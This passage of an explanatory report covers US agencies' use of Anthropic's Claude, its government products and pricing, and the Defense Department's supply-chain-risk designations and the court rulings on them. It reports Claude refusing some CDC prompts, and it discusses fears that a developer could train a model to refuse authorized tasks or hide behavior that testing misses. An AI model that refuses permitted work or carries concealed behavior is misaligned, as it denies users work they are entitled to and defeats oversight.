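| NASA | Ended at least some access | None | No final action shown |
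| Commerce | Removed Anthropic's products from several offices | None | No final action shown |

These responses are better evidence of whether agencies had access to Anthropic's tools than of how much they used them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request for a model, and Homeland Security could have blocked Anthropic's tools even if few of its staff used them.

There is even less evidence about how agencies access Claude. GSA may have obtained Claude for USAi through a cloud provider, but the court doesn't identify one. The HHS phrase "enterprise Claude" could mean the Claude Enterprise product or just department-wide access.

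The court also mentions the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used a commercial version of Claude in 2025. The model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with outside partners to fix the problem. A contractor that had been using Claude to serve the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competitor after the president's directive.

Civilian agencies were free to resume using Claude within a month. On March 26, the California court issued a preliminary injunction that restored the status quo from before the directive, although it didn't require anyone to use Claude. The government complied for the next five months. The court doesn't say when particular agencies resumed, and some may have taken much longer than others.

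NASA appears to have returned quickly. The court cites news reports from around April that NASA was deploying Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work, and that the White House budget office was preparing to let other agencies use it. HHS has since given Anthropic a sole-source award, meaning one without competing bids, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026).

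### Claude for Government and FedStart

Claude for Government, the product that Veterans Affairs suspended, is an application that Anthropic sells directly to public bodies. It began as a partnership with the data company Palantir, which the companies announced later in April 2025. They planned to offer Claude to federal workers through FedStart, a Palantir program that helps software companies meet FedRAMP requirements.

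FedScoop's *Palantir, Anthropic, Google deepen ties on government AI use with Claude partnership* reported that Google Cloud would host the application and that FedStart would let Anthropic offer it at FedRAMP High and IL5. *Google Public Sector and Palantir collaborate to bring Google Cloud to FedStart* (Palmer, 2025) named Anthropic as the first software company to use FedStart on Google Cloud.

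Claude for Government reached FedRAMP High but not IL5. In November 2026, Anthropic listed it at High only and listed a version for classified work as a pilot. Google's 2025 statement about IL5 accreditation concerned only Google's own infrastructure.

Claude for Government is a separate product from Claude on Vertex AI. Agency employees open Claude for Government as a desktop application, while developers use Vertex AI to build an agency's own applications. The approvals are also separate. Claude for Government appears in the FedRAMP Marketplace under Palantir's name, as part of "Palantir Federal Cloud Service – Supporting Services", and Claude on Vertex AI depends on Google's authorization. The two are easy to confuse because Anthropic announced them in the same month, both involved Google Cloud, and both have FedRAMP High status. Because Google Cloud was to host the desktop application,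 someone might wrongly count Veterans Affairs as a Vertex AI customer.

The product names are also easy to confuse. In 2025 Palmer called the FedStart application "Claude for Enterprise", which sounds like Claude Enterprise, a product that is not authorized. The California court says a 2025 agreement with GSA covers Claude Gov, the national security models, but it probably means Claude for Government, which Wilkinson links to that agreement.

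### Prices and growth

GSA, which negotiates purchases for much of the government, announced its OneGov agreement with Anthropic in August 2025. The agreement offered Claude for Government to all three branches of government for $1 per user. In September 2026, when the discount was about to expire, Anthropic extended it by a month (Robles, 2026, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*).

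A new agreement replaced it on October 27. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) describes a 40 percent discount on Claude for Government, Claude Enterprise and the Claude API, with no minimum purchase. State, local, tribal and territorial governments also qualify. Agencies now pay for what they use. Wilkinson notes that this can make costs hard to predict, since a few heavy users may account for much of the bill.

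The discount at first applied only to purchases from Anthropic, which promised to extend it to purchases through cloud providers "in the coming months". Until then, agencies that buy Claude through Vertex AI don't get the discount. Claude for Government is the only FedRAMP-authorized product that Anthropic sells directly, so an agency that needs FedRAMP High and wants the discount immediately has to buy that product.

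Anthropic reported that about 500 federal, state and local organizations were using Claude by October 2026, and that use across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. Weekly users of Claude for Government had increased about eightfold since February, when the president issued his directive. This growth is good evidence that civilian use recovered, but Anthropic published no starting figures, so the 20-fold increase could have begun from very little use.

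These figures aren't split by cloud, so neither they nor Anthropic's examples show how much of the growth came through Vertex AI. Anthropic names Utah, which gave the coding tool Claude Code to 34 developers in ten state agencies, but it doesn't name its federal users. One of them, a security team, used Claude Mythos to find and fix a flaw in a critical system in about two days, after a human test had missed it.

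### The dispute with the Defense Department

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Defense Department has used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Anthropic's terms always prohibited two military uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While these terms were in effect, the department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

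The two sides disagreed over the terms that fall, when they discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

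On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. The California court later pointed out that the threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

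Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) emphasized that Claude was already widely used for defense work such as intelligence analysis. The president's directive came the next day. Hegseth followed it with a broader order barring companies that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

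Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the department's written case in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the company's conduct in the negotiations had made it untrustworthy. He also noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the case file connect the episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

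Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared. Once the department or a contractor has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see the prompts, and a newer version must be tested before it replaces the old one. Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

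The government presented no evidence to contradict Anthropic's account of its own access. By the summer, its lawyers had shifted to arguing that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behavior into a future version of Claude. That risk is harder to dismiss, because testing can miss behavior that a developer has deliberately hidden, but it applies to other AI developers too. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its main reason for treating Claude differently was its distrust of Anthropic.

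### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws on March 3, 2026, and the two designations went before different courts. Only one of the designations is still in force.

The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns national security systems and defines the risk as one that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that Anthropic didn't meet this definition and that the designation was unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

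The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press).

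Bot Mutiny reports that the majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive, so it didn't matter that Anthropic might have good reasons for limiting Claude. It also wasn't enough that Anthropic couldn't reach a model already in use, because the department would need new versions and Anthropic would train them.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage" and should cover only deceptive acts, not a company's open enforcement of its own terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

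Her objection has merit, because every AI developer shapes its models through training, and the majority's definition could cover any developer that refuses a use the department wants. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

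The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. They are much harder to reconcile on why the government acted. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed earlier rulings that had favored the executive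 branch.

### What the remaining designation bars

The surviving designation allows the department to keep removing Claude from its systems and barring Anthropic's products from defense work, both of which it began in March. Its chief information officer gave offices 180 days to remove the products and told them to add the ban to current and future contracts.

Anthropic says the designation applies when Claude is a direct part of a defense contract or subcontract, and that it doesn't cover civilian agencies, state and local governments, or a defense contractor's other business. Huamani's description of the ruling is consistent with this. Lin's decision supports the point about contractors' other business, because she struck down Hegseth's broader ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic.

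A contractor could therefore use Claude on Vertex AI for a bank or a civilian agency but not build it into software for the Army. Switching to Bedrock wouldn't help, because the exclusion covers Anthropic's products regardless of which cloud hosts them. It is less clear whether the contractor could use Claude to draft code or documents that later become part of a defense product. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on such work, so a contractor would need an answer from its contracting officer.

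If the news reports that Lin cites are correct, the department hasn't applied the exclusion consistently. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, reportedly began deploying Claude Mythos around April 2026, while the surviving designation was in force. The government didn't explain to Lin why it sought Anthropic's help with such work while calling the company a security risk.

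Even if Anthropic won completely, no defense office would have to use Claude. Under Lin's ruling, the department can still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.
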